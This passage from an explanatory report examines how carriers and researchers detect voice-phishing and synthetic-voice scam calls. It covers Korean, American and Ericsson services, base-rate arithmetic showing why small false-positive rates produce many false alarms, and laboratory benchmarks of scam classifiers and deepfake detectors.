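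Four of the 36 measurements were more stable. All four describe the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which averaged 666 Hz in the real voices and 553 Hz in the fake ones. The error rate of a detector using only these four varied by just 3.4 points across the same conditions. But compared with using all 36, its error rate was higher on clean speech, at 17.0%, and only slightly lower on the second set, at 22.9%. Its main advantage is that an investigator could explain to a court why it classified a voice as fake.

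More powerful detectors have the same weakness. The detector in *SONAR* (2025) had an equal error rate of about 6% on audio with 16,000 samples a second. As the sampling rate was reduced to 4,000, the error rate rose towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. Traditional phone lines have a sampling rate between these two. Retraining the detector on audio with the same limited range restored most of its accuracy, so a carrier with enough recordings of real calls can greatly reduce the problem.

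In August 2026, 박 (2026), in *[단독] LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화*, reported that LG Uplus had begun to collect original call audio from ixi-O users who agree to it. Those users' recordings no longer stay on the phone. The company had previously trained its models on text, which cannot improve a detector that depends on sound.

Compression can also make an honest caller sound artificial to a detector. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested detectors on speech that had passed through AI-based codecs, which ordinary phone calls do not use. Errors rose as the codecs used less data, and with two of them the detectors mostly misjudged genuine voices. If carriers adopted such codecs to save capacity, they would have to retest their fraud warnings.

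Even a perfect synthetic-voice detector would flag legitimate calls that banks and clinics make with synthetic voices, and it would miss scams in which people do the talking. People played the courier, the police officer and the prosecutor in the Jinju case, so such a detector should not have raised an alert at any point.

### How the services differ

AT&T's and Ericsson's designs run in the network, and the others on the phone.

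| Service | Basis for judgement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| KT WhoWho 3.0 | Words, tone, speaking rate, voiceprint, synthetic voice | Warning with the reason for it |
| LG Uplus ixi-O | Words, voiceprint, synthetic voice | Pop-up and sound |
| SK Telecom A.dot | Words and conversation patterns | "Suspicious", then "Danger" |
| Samsung Phone app | Words | "Suspicious", then "Warning" |
| Google Scam Detection | Speech patterns common in fraud | One alert with sound and vibration |
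| AT&T digital receptionist | Caller's answers to its questions | Connects the call, takes a message or hangs up |
| Ericsson's designs | Sound, call data, voiceprint, conversation | Warning during the call |

KT has changed its service the most. Version 1 analysed words, and version 2 added the two voice checks. Version 3, launched in November 2026, also analyses tone and speaking rate, according to *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬* (차, 2026). A transcript leaves out both, although "You must do this now" may be a friendly reminder or a threat depending on how the caller says it. But an impatient debt collector may sound much like a fake prosecutor, so tone probably works best as an addition to the words. The new version also shows customers why it has warned them, so they can check the reason against what they have just heard.

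After the call ends, SK Telecom's app labels the number unless the customer taps "Not Voice Phishing". It then warns the customer if the number calls again or if they try to call it back. Financial News' *SKT* (2025) also describes a separate feature that warns customers when a malicious app tries to redirect their outgoing calls. In Jinju, that warning could have come when the victim believed they were talking to the police.

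Since 30 September 2026, SK Telecom's customers have also been able to report voice spam from the app to the Korea Internet & Security Agency. The agency received about 1,300 reports in the first month and combines them with reports from other sources to choose numbers for the carriers to block, according to *SKT 에이닷 음성스팸 신고 '1300건'⋯KISA, "이통사와 협업 음성스팸 분석 성과* (최, 2026). It plans to connect KT's and LG Uplus's apps during 2027.

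Samsung's detector is built into the phone app on Galaxy phones with One UI 8.0 or later. SK Telecom's detector, like Google's, is off by default, so it protects only customers who turn it on.

### Listening from inside the network

AT&T's design avoids most of the problems of listening to a private conversation by questioning the caller first. In September 2025, the company was testing a "digital receptionist" with selected customers. According to *Tired of Screening Spam Calls?* (Markus, 2025), it answers in the customer's place, asks who is calling and why, and tries to establish whether the caller is human and how urgent the matter is. Several large language models interpret the caller's speech and produce the replies. The customer can follow a live transcript, pick up at any time, and exempt trusted numbers from screening.

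Because the models run in AT&T's network, they can be much larger than those on a phone, and they use none of its battery. But the receptionist leaves the call as soon as it has connected the caller, so nothing checks what the caller says afterwards. It may stop a robocall that cannot answer a question, but a fake courier with the right name and address can answer "What is this in regard to?" convincingly and get through.

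*Deepfake voice detection in telecom networks* (Kiernan, Skiba and Bergstrand, 2026) describes a design from Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment, that would keep analysing the sound of calls inside the system that carries voice over 4G and 5G. Real calls have irregular background noise and uneven timing, while synthetic ones tend to have clean pauses and overly smooth harmonics. The network would combine these clues with data about the call, such as where it came from and whether the caller's radio signal fluctuates as a moving phone's would.

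Running a large model on every call would cost too much, so the design applies simple checks to all calls and deeper analysis only to suspicious ones. If a registered bank uses a synthetic voice, the network can mark the call as verified. Ericsson presents this as a concept, and some of the clues look weak on their own. For example, a person calling from a desk in a quiet room would also have little background noise and a steady signal. A scammer could play recorded street noise, and Ericsson accepts that its detectors will have to improve as attackers do.

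The company has also demonstrated two related services. One monitors the conversation for signs of a scam. The other, described in *Ericsson's AI voice services tackle fraud detection, scams and deepfakes* (Pearce, 2026), uses voiceprints in the opposite way to the Korean services. It compares the caller with the person registered to the number and alerts the recipient if they do not match. This avoids searching a large collection of voiceprints and could expose a spoofed number on a gang's first call. But the carrier would need voiceprints of honest customers, and the system would raise an alarm whenever somebody borrowed a relative's phone.

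### Passing the alert to the bank

An on-screen warning works only if a frightened customer pays attention to it. In May 2025, KT signed an agreement with the Korea Federation of Banks to send its alerts to the banks' fraud detection systems as well. According to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025), KT detects a suspicious call, then the bank monitors the customer's account and blocks withdrawals if necessary. In the Jinju case, such an alert could have reached the bank before the victim asked for the cheque. The audio can stay on the phone under this arrangement, but the bank learns that the customer has received a suspicious call.

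Ericsson's design can also start with the bank, as Britain's Scam Signal does. When a payment looks unusual, the bank asks the carrier whether the customer is on a call, whether the call came from outside their usual contacts and whether it has lasted unusually long. If all three are true, the bank holds the transfer until the customer confirms it.

Ericsson's version can work without analysing the conversation, which makes it easier to offer to every customer. But it can miss a victim who has hung up and walked to a branch, because its first check is whether the customer is on a call. KT's alert could still reach the bank in that case, though only if the customer had installed the app and it had recognised the scam. False alarms also do more harm once a bank is involved, because they can stop honest customers from using their own money.

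### Answering in the customer's place

Some carriers have a machine talk to the scammer in place of the customer. Elisa, a mobile operator in Estonia, has introduced an AI system that answers criminals' calls to waste enough of their time that the fraud becomes unprofitable, according to Telecompaper's *Elisa Estonia implements AI system designed to combat scammers*. GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025) describes another service that diverts scam calls and also collects intelligence from them. LG Uplus offers a milder version, an assistant in ixi-O that answers calls from unknown numbers for the customer. Systems that divert calls need to identify the scammer before the customer answers, so they depend on the pre-answer scores and blocklists that carriers already have. If a score wrongly flags an honest caller, that person ends up talking to a machine designed to keep them on the line.

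## Why a small error rate still produces many false alarms

KT's detector analysed about 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025, and the company reported "detection accuracy" of 91.6%, according to Financial News. That percentage does not show how many honest callers the detector flagged, which depends on the false-positive rate and on how rare scam calls are.

### From error rates to precision

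Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* analysed calls, *bN* are scams, and the detector flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* calls are honest, and the detector flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the flagged scams by all the flagged calls gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 1 in 10,000 of KT's 14.6 million calls were a scam, there would be 1,460 scam calls. A detector with 90% recall would catch 1,314 of them. With a 1% false-positive rate, it would also flag about 146,000 honest calls, so only about 0.9% of its alerts would be correct. The scam rate, recall and false-positive rate in this example are assumptions, not KT's figures.

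A customer who receives five calls a day would get a false alarm about every 20 days and a real scam call about once every five and a half years.

Better recall would hardly help. If the detector caught every scam, precision would rise only to 1.0%. For half of all alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one honest call in 11,000. A higher base rate has a similar effect, as these precision figures for a recall of 90% show:

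| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |

If 1 in 100 of KT's calls had been a scam, the same detector would have produced about 131,000 true alerts and 145,000 false ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes the same calculation for defences against impersonation and recommends publishing precision for a range of base rates, because developers rarely know the true one.

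*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Axelsson considered a small network that produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day. Even an alarm that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. Axelsson also cited research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. A precision of 0.9% is far below what those operators would have tolerated, although phone customers are not control-room staff.

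### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all calls that a system judges correctly. If 1 in 10,000 calls is a scam, a detector that never alerts anyone is 99.99% accurate. The assumed detector, which catches 1,314 scams, is only 99.0% accurate.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects that accuracy gives a harmless event the same weight as a detected attack. Harmless events are so numerous that they determine the score. Test collections often hide this problem because attacks make up a much larger share of them than of real traffic. Erbacher mentions one in which 40% of the examples were attacks. On a test with 1,000 scam calls and 1,000 honest ones, a detector that catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls would flag 900 scams and 10 honest calls, a precision of about 99%.

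There is evidence of the same effect in phishing website detection. *PhreshPhish* (2025) tested several models on collections where 5% to 0.05% of the sites were fraudulent, and every model did worse as that share fell.

The term "detection rate" can also cause confusion. Erbacher found that some security papers use it for recall and others for precision. If the assumed detector had 90% precision as well as 90% recall, it would have raised 146 false alarms in six months instead of 146,000.

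### How common are scam calls?

Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, monitored more than 100,000 unused phone numbers between June 2025 and February 2026, with some breaks, and received calls in 65 countries. An American number received about 2.6 calls a day, compared with about 0.016 a day, or one every two months, for a number elsewhere.

Based on these figures, unsolicited calls would make up about 34% of all calls in the United States and 0.3% elsewhere if a customer also received five ordinary calls a day. The share of scams must be lower, because the researchers' recordings also included silent calls, advertising, political messages and a town's notice about hazardous waste collection.

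The American result may also be atypical. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a consumer group's figures that work out to 7.5 robocalls per American per month, about a tenth of what the unused numbers in their study received. Outside the United States, about nine in ten numbers received none of the calls counted. The study probably also misses targeted scams, because gangs working from leaked customer records have little reason to call unused numbers.

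*A Machine Learning Approach To Prevent Malicious Calls Over Telephony Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 billion call records from the last three months of 2016. The records came from users of TouchPal, a Chinese app that lets people label callers. About 73 million records, or 0.8%, involved numbers labelled as harassment or fraud. When the researchers rang a sample of these numbers, most did not answer, but some belonged to salespeople, so 0.8% is too high an estimate of the share of scam calls. The records also include calls that the users made, however, so labelled numbers would make up more than 0.8% of incoming calls.

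Companies that sell call screening publish much larger percentages, partly because they leave out most legitimate calls. Truecaller's *Global Insights Report 2026* ranks countries by "spam intensity", the share of spam among calls from unknown numbers. Hiya (2023) announced that 10% of all phone calls in 2022 were spam or fraud, but the ratios in its report on late 2024 cover only unknown callers. Those ratios count the calls that Hiya flagged.

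The share of calls a detector flags is a poor measure of the base rate because it includes false positives. That share is *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*), so the assumed detector flags 1.01% of calls when only 0.01% are scams. A carrier could correct for this if it knew the false-positive rate exactly, but a small error in that rate would greatly distort the estimate. If the carrier believed the rate was 0.9% when it was 1%, it would estimate the base rate at 0.12%, twelve times the true value.

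One way to estimate the share of calls that are scams is to check a random sample, including calls the detector let through. But if 1 call in 10,000 is a scam, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one, too few for a reliable estimate. The assumed rate is therefore plausible but unproven, and the true rate probably differs greatly between countries. For Brazil, Altwlkany and colleagues cite a Hiya estimate of 28 spam calls per person a month, 17% of them fraudulent. If each person also receives five ordinary calls a day, nearly 3% of calls would be scams.

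### Repeated checks and difficult calls

A detector that follows a conversation checks it many times, and each check is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest call. If the errors are independent, 20 checks produce a false alarm in 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of honest calls. At StreamFraudNet's pace, a ten-minute call would get 296 scores. If a phone raised an alert whenever any score crossed the threshold, 26% of honest calls would trigger a false alarm under the same assumptions.

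False alarms on the same call tend to occur together. Neighbouring scores share most of their audio, and a bank call that sounds suspicious after two minutes will probably still sound suspicious after three. If a detector checks each call 20 times with a 0.1% false alarm rate per check, the share of legitimate calls it flags lies between 0.1%, if every check on a call makes the same mistake, and about 2%, if the errors are independent. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms per call, not per check. Requiring two suspicious scores in a row would remove some false alarms but delay the warning.

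The false-positive rate also depends on which honest calls the developers test. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that its system wrongly flagged five of 76 harmless conversations, or 6.6%. These conversations resembled common scams, and included genuine bank alerts, recruiters' approaches and relatives' requests for help. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5%.

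If 5% of honest calls are like these, and the detector flags 6.6% of them but only 0.1% of the others, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.4%. More than three-quarters of the false alarms come from the difficult 5%. These are often calls that customers need to take. KT has acknowledged false alarms on ordinary calls about billing and payment, according to Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones*.

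### When an alert is worth its cost

Low precision does not by itself make a warning worthless. Let *p* be the probability that a call is a scam, *c* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss that an alert would avert if the call is a scam. Alerting costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and staying silent costs *pL*. The alert is worthwhile when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

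Suppose, using invented figures, that the average scam call costs its target $500, because most people hang up but a few lose thousands of dollars. A warning persuades some victims to stop, which prevents an average of $200 in losses per scam call. A false warning does the equivalent of $2 in harm through interruption and worry. A warning is then worthwhile when the probability of a scam exceeds 2/202, or about 1%, so the phone should warn the customer even if 98 out of 100 such calls are honest.

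Blocking a scam call averts the whole $500 loss, but a wrong block costs more than a wrong warning. If a wrong block costs $100 on average, blocking is better than doing nothing when the probability of a scam is above 100/600, or 17%. Compared with a warning, a block averts another $300 if the call is a scam and costs another $98 if it isn't, so blocking is better than warning only above 98/398, or about 25%. With these amounts, the carrier should warn the customer when the probability is between 1% and 25% and block the call above that.

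Vo and colleagues recommend that a detector's output lead to a review instead of an automatic block. Li and colleagues required their system to let at least 99.99% of honest calls through. Ho and colleagues argue that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

The calculation leaves out that customers may ignore warnings if they see too many. If most do, and a warning prevents only $20 in losses instead of $200, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. A carrier that chose its threshold assuming people always read the warnings would send too many, making them less effective.

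The rule also needs the true probability that a call is a scam, which a classifier's score may not be. Suppose a model was trained on equal numbers of scam and honest calls. In that collection, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the call is a scam. On a network with one scam for every 9,999 honest calls, the same score means odds of 19 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2%. A call would need a score above 0.99 to reach the 1% threshold for a warning and above 0.9997 to reach the 25% threshold for a block.

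### Screening fewer calls

A carrier can raise the base rate by choosing which calls to analyse. Suppose 80% of KT's 14.6 million calls came from saved contacts and all the scams came from unknown numbers. If the detector skipped calls from contacts, it would analyse 2.92 million calls, and the base rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. False alarms would fall from 146,000 to about 29,000, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 4.3%.

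The real gain would probably be smaller, because calls from friends are easy to recognise as honest, while unknown callers include the couriers, clinics and banks that sound most like scammers. If the false-positive rate among unknown callers were 3% instead of 1%, only 1.5% of flagged calls would be scams.

In the TouchPal records, 13.6% of the calls labelled as harassment or fraud came from numbers in the recipient's contacts. This gives a rough idea of the share of bad calls a detector would miss by skipping contacts. Li and colleagues suspect that many of the numbers belonged to salespeople whom some users had saved and others had reported, but spoofing can't be ruled out from the records.

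A first check on the phone, like the one that runs before Google's Scam Detection, further reduces the number of calls the speech model analyzes. Suppose this check sends the model 80% of scams and 2% of honest calls. Scams then make up about 0.4% of the calls the model analyzes. If the model keeps its 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate on these calls, the phones give about 1,050 true alerts and 2,900 false ones, a precision of 26%. However, the two checks together catch only 72% of scams, because the model never analyzes the 20% that the first check screens out.

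## Laboratory tests on transcripts and recordings

The calculations above assumed a 1% false-positive rate. Laboratory tests could measure the rate instead, because the researchers know which of their calls are scams. But the results depend heavily on which legitimate calls are included, and one of the most detailed tests includes no legitimate calls.

### Predicting the scammer's next demand

In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) assume that a detector has already recognised a call as voice phishing, and try to predict what the scammer will demand and how soon. The prediction affects the response, since a phone could warn against installing an app, while a bank could hold a payment.

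They took 5,645 scam calls from *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025), a Chinese collection. Its public part is entirely synthetic: a language model wrote the conversations and speech software read them out. Two large language models, Claude and GPT-4o, then labelled the scammers' 35,340 utterances using a scheme of six tactics:

- Initial contact: reaching the victim by call, text or recorded message. The calls in the collection start part-way through, so this tactic never appears.
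- Trust building (24% of utterances): posing as an authority or building rapport.
- Psychological pressure (27%): creating fear or urgency, or offering a benefit.
- Information gathering (32%): asking for personal or bank details, or getting the victim to install an app or visit a fake website.
- Financial exploitation (1.4%): telling the victim to move money.
- Evasion (1.4%): cutting the victim off from family, bank or police, or disappearing.

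The other 15% of utterances had no tactical purpose. The labels are less certain than the two models' agreement suggests. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.94 between the models. It was 0.69 between two people who relabelled a sample, and between 0.51 and 0.66 when their labels were compared with the models'.

Lee and colleagues treat information gathering and financial exploitation as the harms to predict. About 86% of the calls reach information gathering, but only 6.4% reach a demand for money. Callers tell the victim to withdraw cash in only seven utterances, so the collection contains almost no training examples like the demand in Jinju.

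After each scammer utterance, a model estimates the probability that a harm will occur within the next few utterances, and an alarm goes off if the estimate passes a threshold. Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that the alarm went off in at most 10% of the calls that never reached that harm. They then counted how many utterances before the harm the alarm went off. The table gives the share of calls where the alarm went off at least one scammer utterance before the harm, then the share where it had not gone off by the time of the harm. In the remaining calls, it went off on the utterance containing the demand.

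| Model | Information only (935 calls) | Money only (27 calls) | Information, then money (40 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on which tactic follows which | 0% early, 100% missed | 33% early, 4% missed | 3% early, 10% missed |
| Text classifier | 68% early, 7% missed | 81% early, 0% missed | 70% early, 13% missed |
| Text classifier with tactic labels | 57% early, 13% missed | 89% early, 0% missed | 75% early, 8% missed |
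| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, text only | 0% early, 100% missed | 93% early, 0% missed | 18% early, 30% missed |

The text classifier, a fairly small Chinese language model, gave the most dependable early warnings. Adding tactic labels seems to help with demands for money, but only by two calls in each of the last two columns, and it made the classifier worse at predicting requests for information. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini was best at recognising abrupt demands for money and poor at everything else under this limit.

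The tactic labels in these results came from software that sometimes made mistakes. When predicting whether the next utterance would demand money, GPT-4.1-mini had an average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.67 with the original labels, 0.51 with no labels, and 0.30 with the software's labels. A detector that works in stages can therefore lose more from errors in an early stage than it gains from the extra information.

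In one example, a fake customer-service agent offers a coupon to anyone who downloads an app. The classifier with tactic labels scored the risk of a demand for money at 0.99 when the agent sent the link, two utterances before the request for payment. In another, the caller opens by saying that the victim's son is being held abroad and immediately demands a ransom. The same classifier scored that demand at 0.04 because no build-up had preceded it.

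A "false alarm" in this test is an alarm in a scam call that never reaches the predicted harm. Of the 1,130 test calls, 67 include a demand for money. The 10% limit allows about 106 false alarms among the other 1,063, so even a model that caught all 67 could be right in only 39% of its alarms. A customer would still benefit from a false alarm of this kind, since the call is a scam. But the test does not measure how often the models would raise an alarm on an honest call.

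The lead times are also hard to convert into minutes because these calls average 6.3 scammer utterances, while a real Korean scam call lasts about ten minutes.

Recognising what a caller is doing is difficult for other models too. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source language models on four tasks based on varied Korean phone conversations. Some of the larger models performed steadily on several tasks, but models of every size had low accuracy in classifying the topic of a call and recognising the structure of the dialogue. A detector with these weaknesses might correctly flag a scam but give the customer the wrong reason.

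### Honest calls that sound like scams

Sim and Kim (2025), in *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision*, noticed that earlier Korean detectors had achieved almost perfect accuracy on honest calls that hardly anyone would mistake for a scam. They wrote 58 honest calls that are harder to tell from scams. In these calls, people tell friends about a scam call, report one to the police, discuss a loan or confirm their details for a credit card delivery. In one, a real police officer tells someone that their account may be connected to a fraud case. The officer asks them to come to the station with their ID and bank records, but never asks them to transfer or withdraw money.

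Sim and Kim used 219 transcripts of real scam calls, most of them published by South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Service. They wrote another 35 themselves because ChatGPT's attempts were unrealistic. Reviewers corrected transcription errors and filled in gaps by hand, so the test doesn't include the mistakes a phone's speech recogniser would make.

Sim and Kim's detector was a Korean version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It divided a transcript into blocks, scored each from 0 to 10 and averaged the scores, giving longer blocks more weight. The prompt listed 11 warning signs, such as an instruction to hand cash to another employee. They compared the detector with GPT-4o and with KoBERT, a smaller and older Korean language model.

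| Detector | Accuracy with 216 ordinary honest calls | Accuracy with the 58 difficult ones |
|---|---|---|
| KoBERT | 98.5% | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 with warning signs | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o with warning signs | 100% | 99.1% |

Both tests also included 54 scam calls. If these were the same calls each time, as seems likely from the numbers, the false-positive rates can be estimated from the accuracy. KoBERT made 4 mistakes in the first test and 49 in the second. Even if all 4 mistakes in the first test were missed scams, it must have flagged at least 45 of the 58 difficult honest calls (78%) in the second. Llama 3 missed no scams in the first test, so its 6 mistakes in the second were all false alarms, a rate of about 10%. With so few calls, the true rate could be between about 5% and 21%. GPT-4o flagged one honest call.

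The Llama 3 result is also the best of six that Sim and Kim got with different block lengths. The other five ranged from 87.5% to 91.1%.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TeleAntiFraud 2.0*, systematically generate honest calls that are hard to tell from scams. They start with a summary of a reported fraud and have language models continue the same conversation in different ways, with up to three continuations at each of four steps. The caller might demand a password in one version and let the customer check with the official institution in another. Both versions have the same people, opening and early talk of risk. Speech software then reads out the dialogues in Chinese. Each monthly set contains 600 fraudulent and 300 lawful calls, and stays fixed once released so that researchers can compare later results with earlier ones.

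Three text classifiers perfectly distinguished the scams from unrelated or ordinary honest calls. Their macro-F1 fell to between 0.65 and 0.68 when they had to distinguish the scams from lawful versions of the same conversations. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for scams and honest calls, where F1 combines precision and recall and a perfect score is 1.

When Liu and colleagues ran audio models on the recordings, or gave transcripts of them to a language model, the systems tended to flag too many legitimate calls. Some put nearly every call in the same class. Because two-thirds of the calls in this test are scams, a detector that labeled every call a scam would have an F1 of 0.80 for scams, but a macro-F1 of only 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 100%.

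### Real recordings

In *Towards Reliable and Practical Phishing Detection*, Cho and Seo (2025) used real scam calls and real speech recognition. They trained small language models on about 3,000 scam calls that the public had reported in South Korea between August 2022 and June 2023. The main test used 365 other scam recordings from the financial regulator and 365 legitimate calls, including some about finance. They could not obtain recordings of genuine police or government calls, so the test does not show how often the models would wrongly flag them.

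KoBERT reached an accuracy of 94.2% and a recall of 96%. mBERT, a multilingual model, had a slightly higher accuracy of 95.4% but a lower recall of 91%. With equal numbers of scam and honest calls, these figures imply that KoBERT flagged about 7.5% of the honest calls and mBERT fewer than 1%. These estimates are rough because the published totals do not give the two kinds of scam in the test equal weight, but they show that two detectors with nearly the same accuracy could cause very different numbers of false alarms. If 1 call in 10,000 were a scam and KoBERT flagged 7.5% of honest calls, about 0.1% of the calls it flagged would be scams.

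The choice of speech recogniser mattered much more than the choice between these two models. KoBERT's accuracy was 69.1% with a recogniser that Cho and Seo had trained on Korean speech, including low-quality telephone audio, and 95.9% with the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper. This seems to conflict with *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, in which large language models had an average F1 of 0.99 on both raw and corrected transcripts. The difference is probably because large models can infer a garbled word from context more easily than a small classifier can. The Turkish recogniser may also have made fewer mistakes.

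Cho and Seo also tested the models on types of scam that were missing from their training data. When they trained KoBERT only on fake loan offers and tested it on scams in which callers posed as officials, it classified 88.4% of calls correctly. When they swapped the two types, accuracy fell to 54.7%, barely better than chance. Accuracy on known scams therefore doesn't reliably predict accuracy on new ones.

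*One Size Fits All?* compares large models with ones small enough to run on a phone, using transcripts of real Chinese scam and honest calls. The researchers had not trained any of the models specifically for this task. The false-positive rates below assume equal numbers of scam and honest calls, which fits the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Implied false-positive rate |
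|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, reasoning before it answers | 100% | 70% | 43% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, answering directly | 50% | 83% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 100% | 0% |

The small models caught nearly all the scams only when they also flagged a large share of the honest calls. These models date from 2025, and a carrier would train its own on scam calls first. Sim and Kim's results suggest that this training helps a lot, because the same Llama 3 model never exceeded 88.4% on their difficult test without fine-tuning.

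A test on real calls can still be too easy. In *A Multimodal Voice Phishing Detection System Integrating Text and Audio Analysis* (2025), Korean researchers collected 2,542 real scam conversations and 21,950 honest ones, transcribed with Whisper. To balance the collection, they had ChatGPT write new scam scenarios based on 762 of the real ones. They then held out a tenth of the combined data for testing. A scam in the test data could therefore have a reworded copy in the training data, which would make the high scores they report easier to achieve. Keeping each original and its copies together in either the training or the test data would have prevented this.

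### An early warning or a reliable one

*TeleAntiFraud 2.0* pairs fraudulent calls with lawful versions that begin in the same way. A detector that analyses only the words must give both calls the same score until they diverge, so any warning before that point goes to both customers. Such a detector therefore cannot always be both early and accurate. For example, the Jinju gang opened with a courier delivering a new card, and one of Sim and Kim's honest scenarios is a call to confirm details for a card delivery. An alarm at that stage would have been correct in the Jinju case but a false alarm for most people expecting a card.

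Waiting also gives the model more context. Cho and Seo transcribed calls in segments of 16 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their model did much better when it analysed everything said so far than when it judged each new segment separately, because some of what scammers say is harmless conversation.

Cho and Seo report that their system detected 87% of scam calls in the first fifth of the conversation and another 7% by the end of the second fifth. These figures are not strong evidence for early detection, because they measured them at a setting that caught every scam but had only 50% precision in a test where half the calls were scams. A system that flagged every call would have the same precision and would also flag scams early.

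Detectors may score better early in a call if developers train them to do so. Vo and colleagues trained StreamFraudNet only to classify complete calls, and conclude that its training also needs to account for delay. To compare such systems fairly, researchers could limit the false-alarm rate before measuring lead time, as Lee and colleagues did. None of the tests described here does this with honest calls.

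### Synthetic voices on a telephone line

Test results for synthetic-voice detectors depend heavily on which voice generators the researchers include. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tested two detectors on ASVspoof 5, a widely used collection of real and fake speech, and found equal error rates of 9.1% and 8.3%. On fake speech from generators that use AI-based codecs, the rates rose to 33.1% and 31.2%. Training the detectors on codec-based speech reduced the error rates on those fakes to about 10%, but raised them on ASVspoof 5 to 52% and 68%, which is worse than guessing.

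The retrained detectors had learned to recognise traces of particular codecs, so they might also flag genuine voices sent through those codecs, the error that Kim and colleagues observed. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applied seven AI-based codecs to three existing collections. Detection became much less accurate, and the systems trained on codec-processed speech were the most fragile. Developers often train detectors on real speech that has passed through a codec, as a substitute for fakes, which teaches the detectors to treat the codec as evidence of a fake.

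Podonos, which runs a leaderboard for fake-voice detectors, has prepared a test closer to ordinary phone calls. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one of the competing products, describes two telephone versions of the same 4,524 clips. The first imitates landlines, older mobile networks and internet calls by keeping only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz and applying one of five codecs. The second imitates 4G and 5G calls, using a wider frequency range and four codecs. Podonos does not tell participants which codec it applied to each clip.

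Podonos scores each detector at its default threshold and counts real voices flagged as fake separately from missed fakes. This is more informative for a carrier than an equal error rate, for which researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results. As of November 2026, Podonos had published no results for either telephone version.

### Why high scores may not carry over to live calls

Recordings and transcripts of real scam calls are scarce because they contain private conversations and are often evidence in criminal cases, so researchers fill the gap with artificial ones. *Arabic Scam and Legitimate Call Conversation Dataset (ASLC-448)* (Tawfik, 2026) contains 448 simulated conversations in nine varieties of Arabic. *Korean Voice Phishing Detection Dataset with Multilingual Back-Translation and SMOTE Augmentations* (Moussavou Boussougou, Hamandawana and Park) expands a Korean collection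 by translating transcripts into other languages and back. This gives a model more varied wording but no new scams.

Artificial calls also tend to be tidier than real ones. Generated scammers follow the script and generated victims answer clearly, while real people interrupt each other, mumble and put the phone down to find their bank card. A detector trained on artificial calls may learn how a language model writes scams instead of how criminals talk.

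All three Korean tests on real scams use recordings from the same financial regulator, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three independent collections would be. These recordings may also differ from calls that victims never reported, and scammers can reword their scripts to avoid detection.

Even with perfect recordings, these tests are too small to measure the false-positive rate that a carrier needs. If a detector flags none of *n* honest calls, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Llama 3 flagged none of Sim and Kim's 216 ordinary honest calls, so its rate on such calls could be as high as 1.4%. In the earlier example, the rate had to be 0.009% for half of all alerts to be right. To show that a detector achieves this, researchers would need about 33,000 honest calls with no false alarms.

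Those calls would also have to resemble the ones customers receive, including calls from banks, couriers and occasionally real police officers. Carriers are better placed than universities to collect them. LG Uplus already receives original audio from customers who agree to share it, and could use it to measure false alarms as well as to train its models.

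## What operators report from live services

A carrier with a live detector has access to millions of ordinary calls, which laboratories lack. South Korean carriers publish the most about detectors that follow the conversation. A dash in the table marks a number that the company did not give with the others.

| Service | Period | Calls analysed | Calls flagged | Claimed accuracy | Claimed savings | Also missing |
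|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT | Two months from 22 January 2025 | – | 1,528 checked | 90.3% | 16 billion won | Missed scams |
| KT | First half of 2025 | 14.6 million | – | 91.6% | 71 billion won | Missed scams, false alarms |
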